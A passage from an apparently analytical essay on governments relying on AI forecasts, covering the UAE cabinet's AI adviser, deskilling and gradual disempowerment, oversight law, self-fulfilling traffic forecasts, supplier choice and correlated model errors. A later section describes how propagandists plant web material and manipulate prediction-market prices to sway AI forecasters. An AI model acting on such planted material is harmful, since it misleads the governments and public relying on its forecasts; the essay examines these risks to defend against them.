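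A defender of fiscal rules would say that limiting ministers' control in this way is the purpose of the rules. Governments adopt them because finance ministers are tempted to spend, and an earlier decision can bind a later one, as the flood agencies' threshold does. This defence is sound if the people who wrote the rule knew how large the forecast errors were and accepted that small changes in a forecast would sometimes cause major disputes, but not if they chose a sharp limit because it was easy to announce.

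A forecast is harder for politicians to reject when rules and public expectations depend on it. A minister could correctly call a £2 billion shortfall meaningless and still be accused of fiddling the rules. An AI forecast could become just as hard to reject if a ministry published it monthly, newspapers reported each change and a spending plan depended on its staying above some figure. To avoid this, a government can write its rules in terms of ranges or require a review before a small change in the forecast leads to a tax rise, but it needs to do so before the forecast becomes well known.

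### The Emirati cabinet's AI adviser

In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, presumably without a vote. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025), the system's role was to support decision-making, analyse these bodies' decisions immediately, give technical advice and make their policies more efficient.

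The trade newsletter Middle East AI News reports that the government deployed the system on federal boards on schedule (*UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*). This shows that the system was appointed, but not what it has done on the boards.

In April 2026 the UAE government renamed the ministerial council that reviews policies, laws and strategies before they reach the Cabinet. It is now called the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The change is part of a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The stated aim is "more autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. That month the prime minister wrote on social media that AI is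 "no longer a tool" and that it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). He was describing a role that goes well beyond advice, though a social media post is weak evidence of how ministers conduct their meetings.

In September the UAE Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, which it presented as a new system. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). They compare proposals with national priorities and practice abroad, and draw their recommendations from an approved set of sources. The system also links new topics to earlier Cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation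 on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, "within a governed framework", to keep work continuous and decisions quick. This system may matter more for control than the advice does. The announcement leaves open how much of the issuing process the software would handle and at what point a minister could stop it.

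The most detailed account of AI in an Emirati government meeting comes from the emirate of Abu Dhabi, not the federal government. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council first used a platform called the AI Committee System in September 2026. Gulf News' *AI is now helping Abu Dhabi’s Executive Council analyse proposals* explains that the platform analyses papers and writes summaries before the meeting, offers questions, fact-checks and recommendations during it, and then produces minutes and a list of actions. Every output links to the original papers, which helps members check it.

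At that meeting the council's chairman approved raising a nursery programme's capacity from 3,000 to 12,000 places by 2029. He also approved a fertility programme that aims for an IVF success rate of 80% by 2030. Both targets are forecasts in a sense, but Gulf News doesn't report whether the platform's analysis supported either number or whether anyone disagreed with the analysis.

The Cabinet's system has some strengths under the two conditions. It works from stated national priorities, so it should track the government's reasons. But it also weighs proposals against past decisions and approved sources, which makes it less likely to show ministers that a priority was a mistake or to find evidence outside those sources. Tracing requires each of the 32 advisers to have at least one person who understands its limits and expects to answer for its effects, and the announcements don't name any.

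Speed is another concern. A strategy that the UAE Cabinet adopted in November aims to at least halve the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Ministers could have more time to think if the saving comes from drafting and gathering documents, but cutting the time for checking and argument creates the pressure that makes people defer to machines. Emirati ministers also don't face a national electorate, so they have one less reason to prepare a defence of their choices.

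WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) quotes participants in a government programme for AI specialists on the question of safeguards. Mohammed Alketbi stressed that the system would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. Sultan AlRaeesi wanted it to come with clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. These are sensible views about what should happen, from people close to the project.

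The published accounts include no recommendations that ministers rejected. There may be many that the government keeps confidential, as cabinets usually do, but it could still publish a count. Even then, an acceptance rate of 98% might mean that the advice was excellent or that ministers weren't paying attention. To find out which, the cabinet office could include a few deliberately flawed recommendations and count how many ministers object to.

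### Losing the ability to disagree

To reject advice, a person needs some idea of what better advice would look like. Learning this takes practice, and AI removes much of that practice. Green cites work going back to 1983 which found that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to decay. When AI handles the easy cases, the people who used to learn on them have to judge only the difficult ones.

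In the earlier example, the ministry's officials doubted 40% of the model's errors and 15% of its sound answers. If they lose practice and doubt only 30% of the errors, but still 15% of the sound answers, they correct six errors instead of eight, and the number of correct answers falls from 76 to 74. A manager who sees that officials make the forecasts worse will reasonably ask them to intervene less, which gives them even less practice. Each step makes sense given the one before, but by the end nobody in the ministry can tell when the model is wrong.

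Some foresight practitioners in the 2025 survey feared losing their skills, but that doesn't show they are losing them. The older research also deals largely with routine tasks, whereas officials never had much feedback on long-range forecasts and may have had less skill to lose. They could still lose knowledge of the subject, such as which company's plans are serious, which statistic changed its definition, and why the last government abandoned the same idea.

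Some AI researchers extend this worry from one ministry to a whole society and call it gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose influence over their institutions through many small delegations, without any AI system seizing power or even malfunctioning. In their account, each delegation saves money or improves a measured result, but refusing the system's advice becomes harder as staff and skills disappear. Governments and companies that limit delegation fall behind those that don't, so they start delegating more. Eventually people still have the formal right to decide but can no longer use it. Xavier, drawing on the International AI Safety Report 2026, lists erosion of autonomy and cumulative dependence of institutions among the systemic risks of AI.

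Ministers have always depended on experts they couldn't check. Few finance ministers could rebuild their own economic model, and democracy has survived this. Depending on software is different because experts are also citizens, who can refuse an order, leak a document, or resign and explain why. A government that wants to do something terrible needs many of them to cooperate, so replacing them with software removes an obstacle even if the software's advice is better.

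AI can strengthen control as well as weaken it. If a forecast costs a few dollars, an opposition party, a town council or a newspaper can commission its own and challenge the minister's, which people outside government have rarely had the staff to do. But this works only if those outsiders can see the ministry's assumptions and the models they use don't all make the same mistakes.

Governments might also notice that they are losing control and reverse course. This would be easy in the early stages, while the original staff are still there. The fiscal example suggests that it gets harder once markets, laws and other agencies rely on the number. In foresight, this process has hardly begun. Most of the practitioners in the 2025 survey used AI only to gather and summarise material. The argument therefore supports preserving certain abilities while that is still easy, but it doesn't show that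 ministers have already lost control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that before designers of semi-automated cars give drivers the job of supervising, they should find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do it in practice, and then train and license them. This advice also applies well to AI forecasting. A ministry could have its analysts write down their own forecasts on a tenth of all questions before they see the model's. This takes some hours each month, but it keeps the analysts in practice and, on short-range questions, shows whether their forecasts still add anything to the model's.

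### What the law requires

Most laws on human oversight protect individuals from automated decisions about them, and mostly don't cover foresight. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A forecast of national electricity demand isn't a decision about anyone in particular. If the forecast leads to a new power line across somebody's farm, a minister or an agency will have approved the line, so that decision isn't solely automated.

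European regulators have tried to stop organisations from satisfying such rules with token human review. The British Information Commissioner's Office says that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a person has merely rubber-stamped, though its guidance concerns decisions about individuals. Canada requires federal agencies to have a human make the final decision when an automated decision is likely to have a high impact, but a minister who signs without reading would seem to satisfy the wording of that requirement.

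The EU's AI Act introduces a wider duty of human oversight. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it called such oversight "strictly necessary" to limit risks to fundamental rights and safety (quoted in Green). A language model that drafts scenarios for 2045 poses little direct risk of that kind, so by the Commission's reasoning the duty would barely apply to ordinary foresight, if at all. A ministry should still have its lawyers check the adopted text for each use, because whether the duty applies can depend on how closely a forecast concerns particular people. For example, a national forecast of reoffending is used for planning, but a score for each offender affects that person's liberty, even if the same supplier produces both from the same data.

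The law requires the least human oversight where a forecast could affect the most people. An individual who loses a benefit needs a remedy, whereas lawmakers expect ministers, parliaments and voters to oversee national policy. That works as long as they can find out what part the model played, because members of parliament can't question a forecast they don't know about.

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If the agency relies on human oversight, it would also have to show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the system without democratic approval. Green also objects that present policies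 let vendors and agencies blame the junior employee who failed to catch an error. Under this procedure, the people who chose the system would have to defend their choice.

For the Swedish forecast, the energy agency would have to state that its AI forecaster has a track record for forecasts months ahead but not decades ahead, that the agency will treat the result as one opinion among several, and that its analysts have shown on short-range questions that they can spot the system's errors. Parliament's energy committee could then question the agency before anyone relies on the forecast.

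The procedure would be slow, and a defence ministry couldn't publish much of what it asks a model. A committee can approve a document without scrutiny as easily as an official can approve a forecast. If the rule covered every use of a chatbot, the important cases would be lost among thousands of trivial ones, so a government would have to limit it to systems whose forecasts feed into large or irreversible decisions. With that limit, the procedure is a better safeguard than a signature because it requires evidence of control before the minister needs it.

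## Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about people can change what they do. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning about an epidemic persuades people to stay at home.

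A government's forecasts are especially prone to both effects because a government has more power than an individual to change what it predicts. A transport ministry that expects heavy traffic, for example, can build a motorway. Companies, councils and investors also act on the forecasts a government publishes, partly because they expect its spending to follow them. If Sweden's grid operator expected heavy industry in the far north and built power lines there, the lines could help attract the industry.

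### The 1989 traffic forecasts

Britain's Department of Transport had good reason to raise its forecasts in 1989, because traffic had grown faster than the top of its forecast range in four of the previous five years, according to Hansard (1989), the parliamentary record. The department now expected vehicle miles to grow by between 83% and 142% from 1988 to 2025. A minister later explained in Hansard (1994) that the range came from different assumptions about economic growth and fuel prices. The range therefore did not show how traffic might depend on the number of roads the government built.

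In May 1989 the UK government published *Roads for Prosperity*, a plan to more than double its programme of major roads (Melia, *Why Did UK Governments Cut Road Building in the 1990s*). The plan followed an approach transport planners call "predict and provide", in which they forecast traffic, calculate how much extra road space it will need, build that much and expect congestion to go away.

If new roads create traffic, a forecast that leads to road building is partly self-fulfilling. But in March 1990 the minister Robert Atkins told parliament that the traffic figures were "demand forecasts, not targets" and that better roads would not measurably affect overall demand, though some drivers might switch to them (Hansard, 1990).

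In 1994 the government's own advisory committee on trunk roads, SACTRA, concluded instead that improving a road can create extra traffic. When a road gets faster, some people drive further or more often, give up the bus, or move further from work. Planners call the result induced traffic. An average road improvement adds about 10% to traffic in the short term and 20% in the long term, according to Travelwest's *Induced Motor Traffic*. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute quotes SACTRA's warning that leaving out "even a small amount" of induced traffic could overstate a road's economic value.

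Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, explains that a model without induced traffic overstates a new road's benefits in two ways. It makes conditions with the road look too good, because it leaves out the drivers the road will attract. It also makes conditions without the road look too bad, because some people would respond to congestion by driving less. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor who was involved in SACTRA's work, has argued for decades against predict and provide, but the existence of induced traffic is not in serious dispute.

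The amount of traffic that new roads induce is disputed. RAND's *A review of induced travel demand*, written for the transport department in 2018, found that most of the evidence came from large cities outside Britain. It also concluded, according to TransportXtra's *Induced traffic ‘doesn’t cancel out benefits of road-building’* (2018), that induced traffic rarely cancels out the benefits of a new road. Goodwin accepts that the new drivers benefit, since otherwise they wouldn't make the trip, but says the delays and pollution they cause other people can outweigh that benefit.

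### What happened by 2025

The government cut the road programme in its 1994 budget and cancelled most of what was left in 1996. Melia interviewed 32 people, including six former ministers, about why. The forecasts had become an argument against building. Critics pointed out in 1991 that even the enlarged programme could never keep pace with the traffic the department expected. One minister recalled a warning that extra roads planned beside the M25, London's orbital motorway, would be adequate for only ten years. He decided the plan was "a ridiculous project". Mass protests and a shortage of public money also contributed, and Melia's interviews can't show how much each factor mattered.

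The target year has now passed. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2025* (2026) gives the outcome, and Hansard (1993) gives the starting point, in kilometres:

| | Billion vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| Actual, 1988 | 233 |
| Low forecast for 2025 | 427 |
| High forecast for 2025 | 565 |
| Actual, 2025 | 343 |

Traffic grew by about 47%, and the total was 20% below the low forecast. The department may have revised the 1988 figure since, but no plausible revision would close a gap that large.

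The self-defeating effect of the forecast, which frightened ministers out of building roads, probably explains only a small part of the missing traffic. England's main roads carried 99 billion vehicle miles in 2025. If the cancelled programme had added 20% to traffic on all of them, the total would have been about 20 billion higher, less than a quarter of the 85 billion shortfall against the low forecast. This is a crude estimate, since new main roads also bring traffic to the local roads around them. But Goodwin reports that official forecasts kept overestimating growth until 2025, even though the later forecasters knew about the cuts. Atkins was wrong that roads make no measurable difference, but he seems to have been right that other things mattered more to the national total.

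The forecasts also distorted later evidence about induced traffic. From about 2002 to 2024, National Highways, which runs England's main roads, estimated induced traffic by comparing the traffic on an improved road with the original forecast for the road without the improvement. Suppose that forecast was 110, but traffic would actually have been 100 and the improvement added 10. The count then matches the forecast, and the evaluators conclude that the improvement created no traffic. National Highways agreed in 2024 to compare improved roads with similar unimproved ones, but Goodwin says this began to affect its published results only in February 2026. An AI model trained on the older evaluations would underestimate how much traffic road improvements create.

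### Deciding first

The Department for Transport renamed its forecasts "projections" in 2022 (Stonham, *DfT’s National Road Traffic projections stir up road building debate*, 2022). Its *National Road Traffic Projections 2022* (2022) has eight scenarios, including a stronger economy, changed travel habits and two routes to cleaner transport. Traffic in England and Wales grows in all of them, by between 8% and 54% from 2025 to 2060, according to the RAC Foundation's *Traffic expected to grow under all scenarios, DfT* (2023). In the core scenario, it grows by 22%.

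The larger change is in how planners use the numbers. The Department for Transport's *Local transport plans* (2026) tells English councils outside London to move away from "predict and provide" and start by asking what outcomes they want. Planners often call this "decide and provide", which Highways News' *How transport authorities should plan for an uncertain future?* explains as choosing a preferred future instead of a predicted one and then helping to bring it about. But the Transport Planning Society says that many adopted plans still use "predict and provide".

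Deciding first makes the government's influence explicit, but councils still need forecasts. A council that wants a third of commuters to take the bus has to estimate whether its bus lanes will attract that many. If it sizes its roads on the assumption that it will meet the target, and commuters keep driving, the roads will be too small. The old method carried a different risk, because councils could end up building for traffic that the new roads themselves would create.

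### Accurate for the world it helps to produce

Perdomo and colleagues stated this problem mathematically. They call a forecast *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For a forecasting rule f, D(f) is the world that results when people act on its forecasts. The rule is *performatively stable* if, with the world held fixed at D(f), no other rule would have a lower average error. It is *performatively optimal* if no other rule g would have a lower average error in the world it produces, D(g), than f has in D(f).

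Suppose a ministry builds enough road for the traffic it forecasts, and that the new roads then attract more:

traffic = 60 + 0.5 × forecast

After each round, the ministry replaces its forecast with the traffic it has just counted:

| Forecast | Resulting traffic | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 110 | 115 | 5 |
| 115 | 117.5 | 2.5 |
| … | … | … |
| 120 | 120 | 0 |

Each upward revision adds half its size in new traffic, so the error halves each time. The forecast is stable when it equals the traffic that results from it, F = 60 + 0.5F, which gives F = 120. An AI forecaster retrained on the latest counts would follow the same path. Its accuracy would improve every year, and its developers would have no reason to suspect that the corrections had raised traffic from 110 to 120.

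Retraining doesn't always settle like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when changes in the model affect outcomes weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions. If traffic rose by 1.2 units for every unit added to the forecast, each correction would produce a larger error than the last.

A forecast of 90 would have produced traffic of 105. Its error of 15 is the largest here, yet it leads to the least traffic. Drivers would queue, because 105 units of traffic would be using roads built for 90, but there would be less noise and pollution than with 120 units on roads built for 120. Which result is better is a political question, and the zero error of the 120 forecast does not settle it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such forecasts, also separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer the outcome.

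A stable forecast can also score worse on accuracy than an unstable one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same reasoning applies to a public forecast that a hydrogen plant will go ahead. Suppose investors follow the forecast, so that the plant's true chance is 60% plus a quarter of the forecast. A forecast of 80% is stable, since 60 + 20 = 80, and its expected Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). A forecast of 95% raises the true chance only to about 84%, so it is overconfident, but its expected score is 0.149. The higher forecast makes the outcome more certain, which improves the expected score by more than the overconfidence worsens it.

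The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate as long as they can't affect the event. A government that pays its AI supplier by Brier score and publishes the forecasts could therefore give the supplier a reason to exaggerate, because published forecasts can affect events.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which repeated retraining leads to the forecasting rule with the highest error of any, when each rule's effect on the world is taken into account. A good track record also can't show that a forecaster didn't influence events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts can shape outcomes and still be indistinguishable from the truth by any practical statistical test.

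### The epidemic that didn't come

A self-defeating forecast looks wrong because people acted on it to prevent what it predicted. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that a forecast of a disease's spread can prompt drastic public health measures and then appear to have been mistaken.

Suppose a health agency's model gives an 80% chance that hospitals will run out of beds within six weeks. The government closes schools and bars, which cuts the chance to 10%, and the beds don't run out. The model's Brier score is 0.64, which is very poor. A rival model that gave a 10% chance scores 0.01, but it scores well because the government acted on the first model's forecast. If the government had believed the rival's forecast instead, it would have done nothing, the chance would have stayed at 80%, and the rival's expected score would have been 0.65.

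The error can then carry into the next forecast. If developers retrain the first model on what happened, it will associate signs like these with mild outbreaks. The next time those signs appear, it forecasts 10%, the government keeps everything open and the hospitals fill up. If the government acts whenever the forecast is above 50%, no forecast can be right, because any forecast above 50% leads to a true chance of 10% and any other forecast leads to a true chance of 80%. Each retraining would move the forecast from one of these values to the other.

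The agency can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, 80% without the closures and 10% with them, which can both be correct. But if the closures happen, nobody can score the 80% forecast, so a forecaster could excuse every false alarm by pointing to some precaution. To limit this, the agency should say beforehand which measures would void the forecast. It can also score the forecast normally for the period before the measures take effect, such as the first two weeks if closures take that long to affect hospital admissions.

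### What to publish

Governments sometimes need to withhold a forecast to stop the public from reacting to it. A finance ministry that put a bank's chance of failure at 30% could start a run on the bank by publishing that figure. But secrecy removes only part of the feedback, because the ministry would still act on the forecast. A leak could also cause more alarm than an announcement. A reasonable compromise is to show the forecast to a parliamentary committee in confidence and publish it once the danger has passed.

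A range makes people less likely to plan around a single figure, but it doesn't account for feedback unless it covers the government's own choices. The 1989 traffic forecast gave a wide range, yet actual traffic still fell outside it, and a minister could not have learned from it that building fewer roads might mean less traffic.

Stating the policy that a forecast assumes takes little effort and lets critics tell later whether the forecaster misjudged the world or the government changed course. But people repeat the number more often than the assumption. A newspaper that reports "traffic to rise 22%" may not say which scenario the figure comes from, and changing "forecasts" to "projections" on the report's cover won't make it do so.

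When the government's decision has a large effect on the outcome, a forecast for each option is the most useful thing to publish. In the road example, the ministry would state that roads built for 90 would carry 105, roads built for 100 would carry 110, and roads built for 120 would carry 120. The minister would then have to defend a choice and couldn't present any of the figures as inevitable. AI makes such sets easy to produce, but each forecast in them is causal, and AI systems have so far handled causal forecasts less reliably than ordinary ones. The department's eight traffic scenarios only partly do this, as they mostly vary the economy, technology and travel habits and don't compare road-building programmes.

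### Prediction as power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thinks prediction has problems beyond error. In her book *Prophecy*, she argues that forecasts are tools that shape the future and are rarely neutral descriptions, so it matters who controls them (outlined in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*). The publisher's summary, Swift Press' *Prophecy* (2026), puts the thesis more strongly: prediction mainly promises power over other people, predictions about humans tend to fulfil themselves, and a free society needs better preparation more than it needs more prediction. Harford quotes her remark that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them go there.

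The argument fits predict and provide fairly well. The department called its forecasts "demand", which made a future that depended partly on its own budget look like something drivers had already chosen. Villagers in the path of a new road had to argue against a figure from a model that the department controlled. An AI model may belong to a private company, which is one reason Harford is not wholly reassured by the prospect of highly accurate computer forecasts.

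Véliz's claim that predictions about people tend to come true is less convincing for national forecasts. British traffic ended up far below the official forecast range, and Japan's births kept falling while its government predicted a recovery. The claim is more convincing where the forecaster controls what happens to the person, as a bank does when it decides whether to grant a loan. Governments also need some prediction in order to prepare, because no country has the resources to prepare equally for everything.

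The strongest argument against withholding forecasts is that a government would still make them, and ministers would act on numbers that nobody else could challenge. The 1989 forecasts helped to justify a huge road programme, but because they were public, critics could use them to show that the programme wouldn't work. If the forecasts had been secret, the department would have had the same power and met less resistance. Pérez-Ortiz also worries that AI forecasts could fulfil themselves by influencing decision-makers and markets, and proposes keeping foresight open to public scrutiny.

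People who object to a bypass need to be able to run the traffic model with a bus lane instead and see what traffic it predicts. The published forecast alone doesn't let them do this. Goodwin complains that official transport models are not always available to outsiders, or documented well enough for them to test other assumptions in time to influence the decision.

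## Choosing a supplier and guarding against shared errors

The terms under which a government acquires a model largely determine whether outsiders can test it. The choice of supplier also determines who else learns what the ministry asks the model, what happens if the supplier withdraws it, and how many other governments are likely to be wrong at the same time.

### Four ways to get a forecast

A government can buy forecasts from a specialist such as Mantic or FutureSearch, or use a general model from a large laboratory such as OpenAI or Google. It can also build a statistical system, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

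| | Secrecy | Cost | Accuracy | Explanation | Ability to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI forecaster | The company sees every question, and the laboratory behind its model may too | Can be a few dollars per forecast | Best record over a few months | Reasons and sources, but a private method | Easy if the ministry keeps its own records |
| General model | The laboratory sees every question | Low per question | Lower, unless the ministry adds research tools | Reasons, which may not be what produced the number | Easy to switch, but the maker can retire the version |
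| Open-weight model in-house | High, if web searches are private too | Computers and specialist staff | Depends on the ministry's tools and training | As above, but staff can rerun the same version | The ministry keeps its copy |
| Own statistical system | Complete | Analysts' time | Good for regular series, poor for one-off events | Every step is open | No supplier, but a few analysts may be hard to replace |

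A government's forecasting questions can be sensitive even when the answers are unremarkable. If a finance ministry asks every morning whether a certain bank will fail, a trader could profit from knowing that it is asking, and the forecasting companies already sell to traders. Using an in-house model only partly solves this, because the search company can still infer the ministry's concerns from the model's searches.

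Open-weight models can be nearly as accurate as leading models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and two colleagues (2026) trained one of OpenAI's open-weight models on forecasting questions, after which it scored about as well as leading models on 113 Metaculus questions. But all four researchers work at Mantic, and few ministries employ people who could repeat the training.

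Officials can easily overlook the statistical system because nobody is selling it. Under British procurement guidance, quoted in the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, officials should start with a problem statement and stay open to alternatives to AI. An analyst with a spreadsheet may be enough to forecast next year's electricity use. A sensible ministry would probably combine several options, using a commercial forecaster for questions it could ask in public and an in-house model for confidential ones.

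### How often models make the same mistake

A ministry that buys forecasts from two companies may get much the same forecast twice. Most AI forecasters run on publicly available language models, so two suppliers can easily be using the same one, and even different models tend to make similar errors.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how closely the models' errors matched. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between models was 0.77, where 0 means that one model's errors cannot be used to predict another's and 1 means that they rise and fall in step. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The average barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably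 seen in training.

The 0.77 figure overstates how many mistakes the models share, because part of every error comes from the event itself. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss, though neither has made a mistake. The models were also old and couldn't search the web.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the coin problem because they show whether two models picked the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.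 For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### What ten forecasters are worth

If ten AI forecasters predict Sweden's electricity use, averaging their forecasts does not reduce the errors they share. The same is true of averaging repeated runs of one model.

If the average correlation between errors is ρ, then N equally accurate forecasters are worth this many independent ones:

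N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | Typical miss of the ten-forecast average | Worth in independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 TWh | 10 |
| 0.2 (typical for people) | 10.6 TWh | 3.6 |
| 0.77 (Spiro's models) | 17.8 TWh | 1.3 |

Hiring more forecasters wouldn't help, because their worth can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.3 when ρ is 0.77. (Spiro gives 1.3 as the worth of just three models, but the formula gives 1.2.)

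In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had copies of one small model bet against each other on quiz questions. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies did no better. By the same formula, ten forecasters from different model families would be equivalent to about 2.2. Because the quiz targets common misconceptions, it may exaggerate how similar the errors are.

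It is better to pick forecasters that make different errors. Aitchison and colleagues tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, and the best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out worsened the combined forecast most because its forecasts were less like the others'. The differences were small. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also reports that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger, redundant one, and that giving each model different evidence helps to prevent herding. A ministry could have one system read company filings and another read news, and compare both with a statistical model that uses neither.

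### When governments share a model

Suppose Sweden, Norway and Finland each have a 10% chance of underestimating demand in a cold winter. If their errors are independent, all three get it wrong in one cold winter in 1,000. If they rely on the same model, all three get it wrong in one in ten. Each country's forecast is as accurate as it would be with separate models, but when the shared model fails, no neighbour has prepared to export power. The three energy ministers may also be reassured that their forecasts agree, even though all three come from one source.

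Using different models may, however, mean that some countries use less accurate ones. If the only alternatives to the best model were wrong in 20% of winters, three independent models would all fail in the same winter only 0.8% of the time, but each country would receive a wrong forecast twice as often as with the best model. Sharing the best model is reasonable if each country can cope with a wrong forecast alone, but it is dangerous if the countries depend on each other's reserves.

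Nobody has measured this harm among governments. Spiro looked for a similar effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect if people were simply learning the truth. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. Across five subject areas, people's errors before ChatGPT had followed much the same pattern as the models' errors. If that holds more widely, an official who consults a model to check for bias may get an answer with the same bias.

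### Planting material for models to read

If an AI forecaster searches the web, outsiders can influence it by publishing material for it to find. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of its 128 answers. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Mistral Large sometimes stated as fact that it had, while Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

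GDI chose topics where models were likely to fail, and other tests found lower rates:

- The British think tank Demos tested five models on stories from a sanctioned Russian organisation. Of 3,000 responses, according to Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, 16.6% failed the test. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* explains that these answers used the material in ways that could spread it, while 52% rejected or rebutted the claims.
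- *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that 5% of 416 chatbot answers in April 2025 supported false claims, and attributed them to gaps in reliable coverage more than to deliberate manipulation.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, also found much lower rates than earlier small studies, especially for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

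The evidence that people try to manipulate AI models is stronger than the evidence that they succeed. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network almost certainly aims to shape models' answers, and found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a web archive that AI developers use for training.

The low rates for ordinary questions are only partly reassuring for foresight teams, because these teams look for weak signals, which mainstream media have barely covered. Searching in smaller languages is also risky. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA* describes a test in which Microsoft's Copilot rejected a false story about a Dane killed in Ukraine when journalists asked in English or French, but confirmed it in Danish, Finnish and Slovene.

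These studies tested factual answers, so they don't show that planted stories have changed a government's forecast. But a planted story could do so if the system counts copies of it as separate evidence. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a strait a 10% chance of closing, then finds a report of mines that is twice as likely to appear if a closure is coming as if it isn't. The chance should rise to 18%. If the system finds the same report on three sites and treats each copy as independent, it arrives at 47%.

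The remedy is to trace each report to its origin and count each origin once. Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI excluded 191 of them, they almost disappeared from Claude's search results, but about as many answers as before agreed with the false claims.

### Moving a market price

Some AI forecasters also use prediction-market prices, which a trader can move. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) experimented on 817 markets on the site Manifold. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in some, lowered it by 5 in others and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days.

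Prices recovered faster in busier markets, and apparently also where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question. The markets averaged only 27 traders, so larger ones are probably harder to move. But trading volume is an unreliable guide to a market's size because some of it may be fictitious. Researchers at Columbia University warned of this problem on Polymarket, according to Fortune (2025).

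Even a small change in a market price matters when a forecast is close to the level that triggers action. Suppose a ministry reopens its grid plan when a forecast reaches 25%, and the forecast is 23%, the average of a model's 22% and a market's 24%. A trader who moves the market to 29% lifts the average to 25.5% and starts the review. Using the market's average price over a week would hardly help, because most of the price change would last longer than that. The ministry should also calculate the forecast without the market price, and have someone investigate if the forecast reaches 25% only when the price is included.

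The experiment shows that such a push can last, but it doesn't show that anyone has used one against a government. Market prices may also become less independent of the models. The Straits Times reported that a founder of Preseen told AFP that AI systems will soon dominate the popular prediction sites.

### Loyalty, slant and guessing

Data centres account for much of the uncertainty about Swedish electricity demand, and the companies that make the leading models want more data centres. A ministry therefore needs to know whether the models' forecasts are biased towards their makers' interests.

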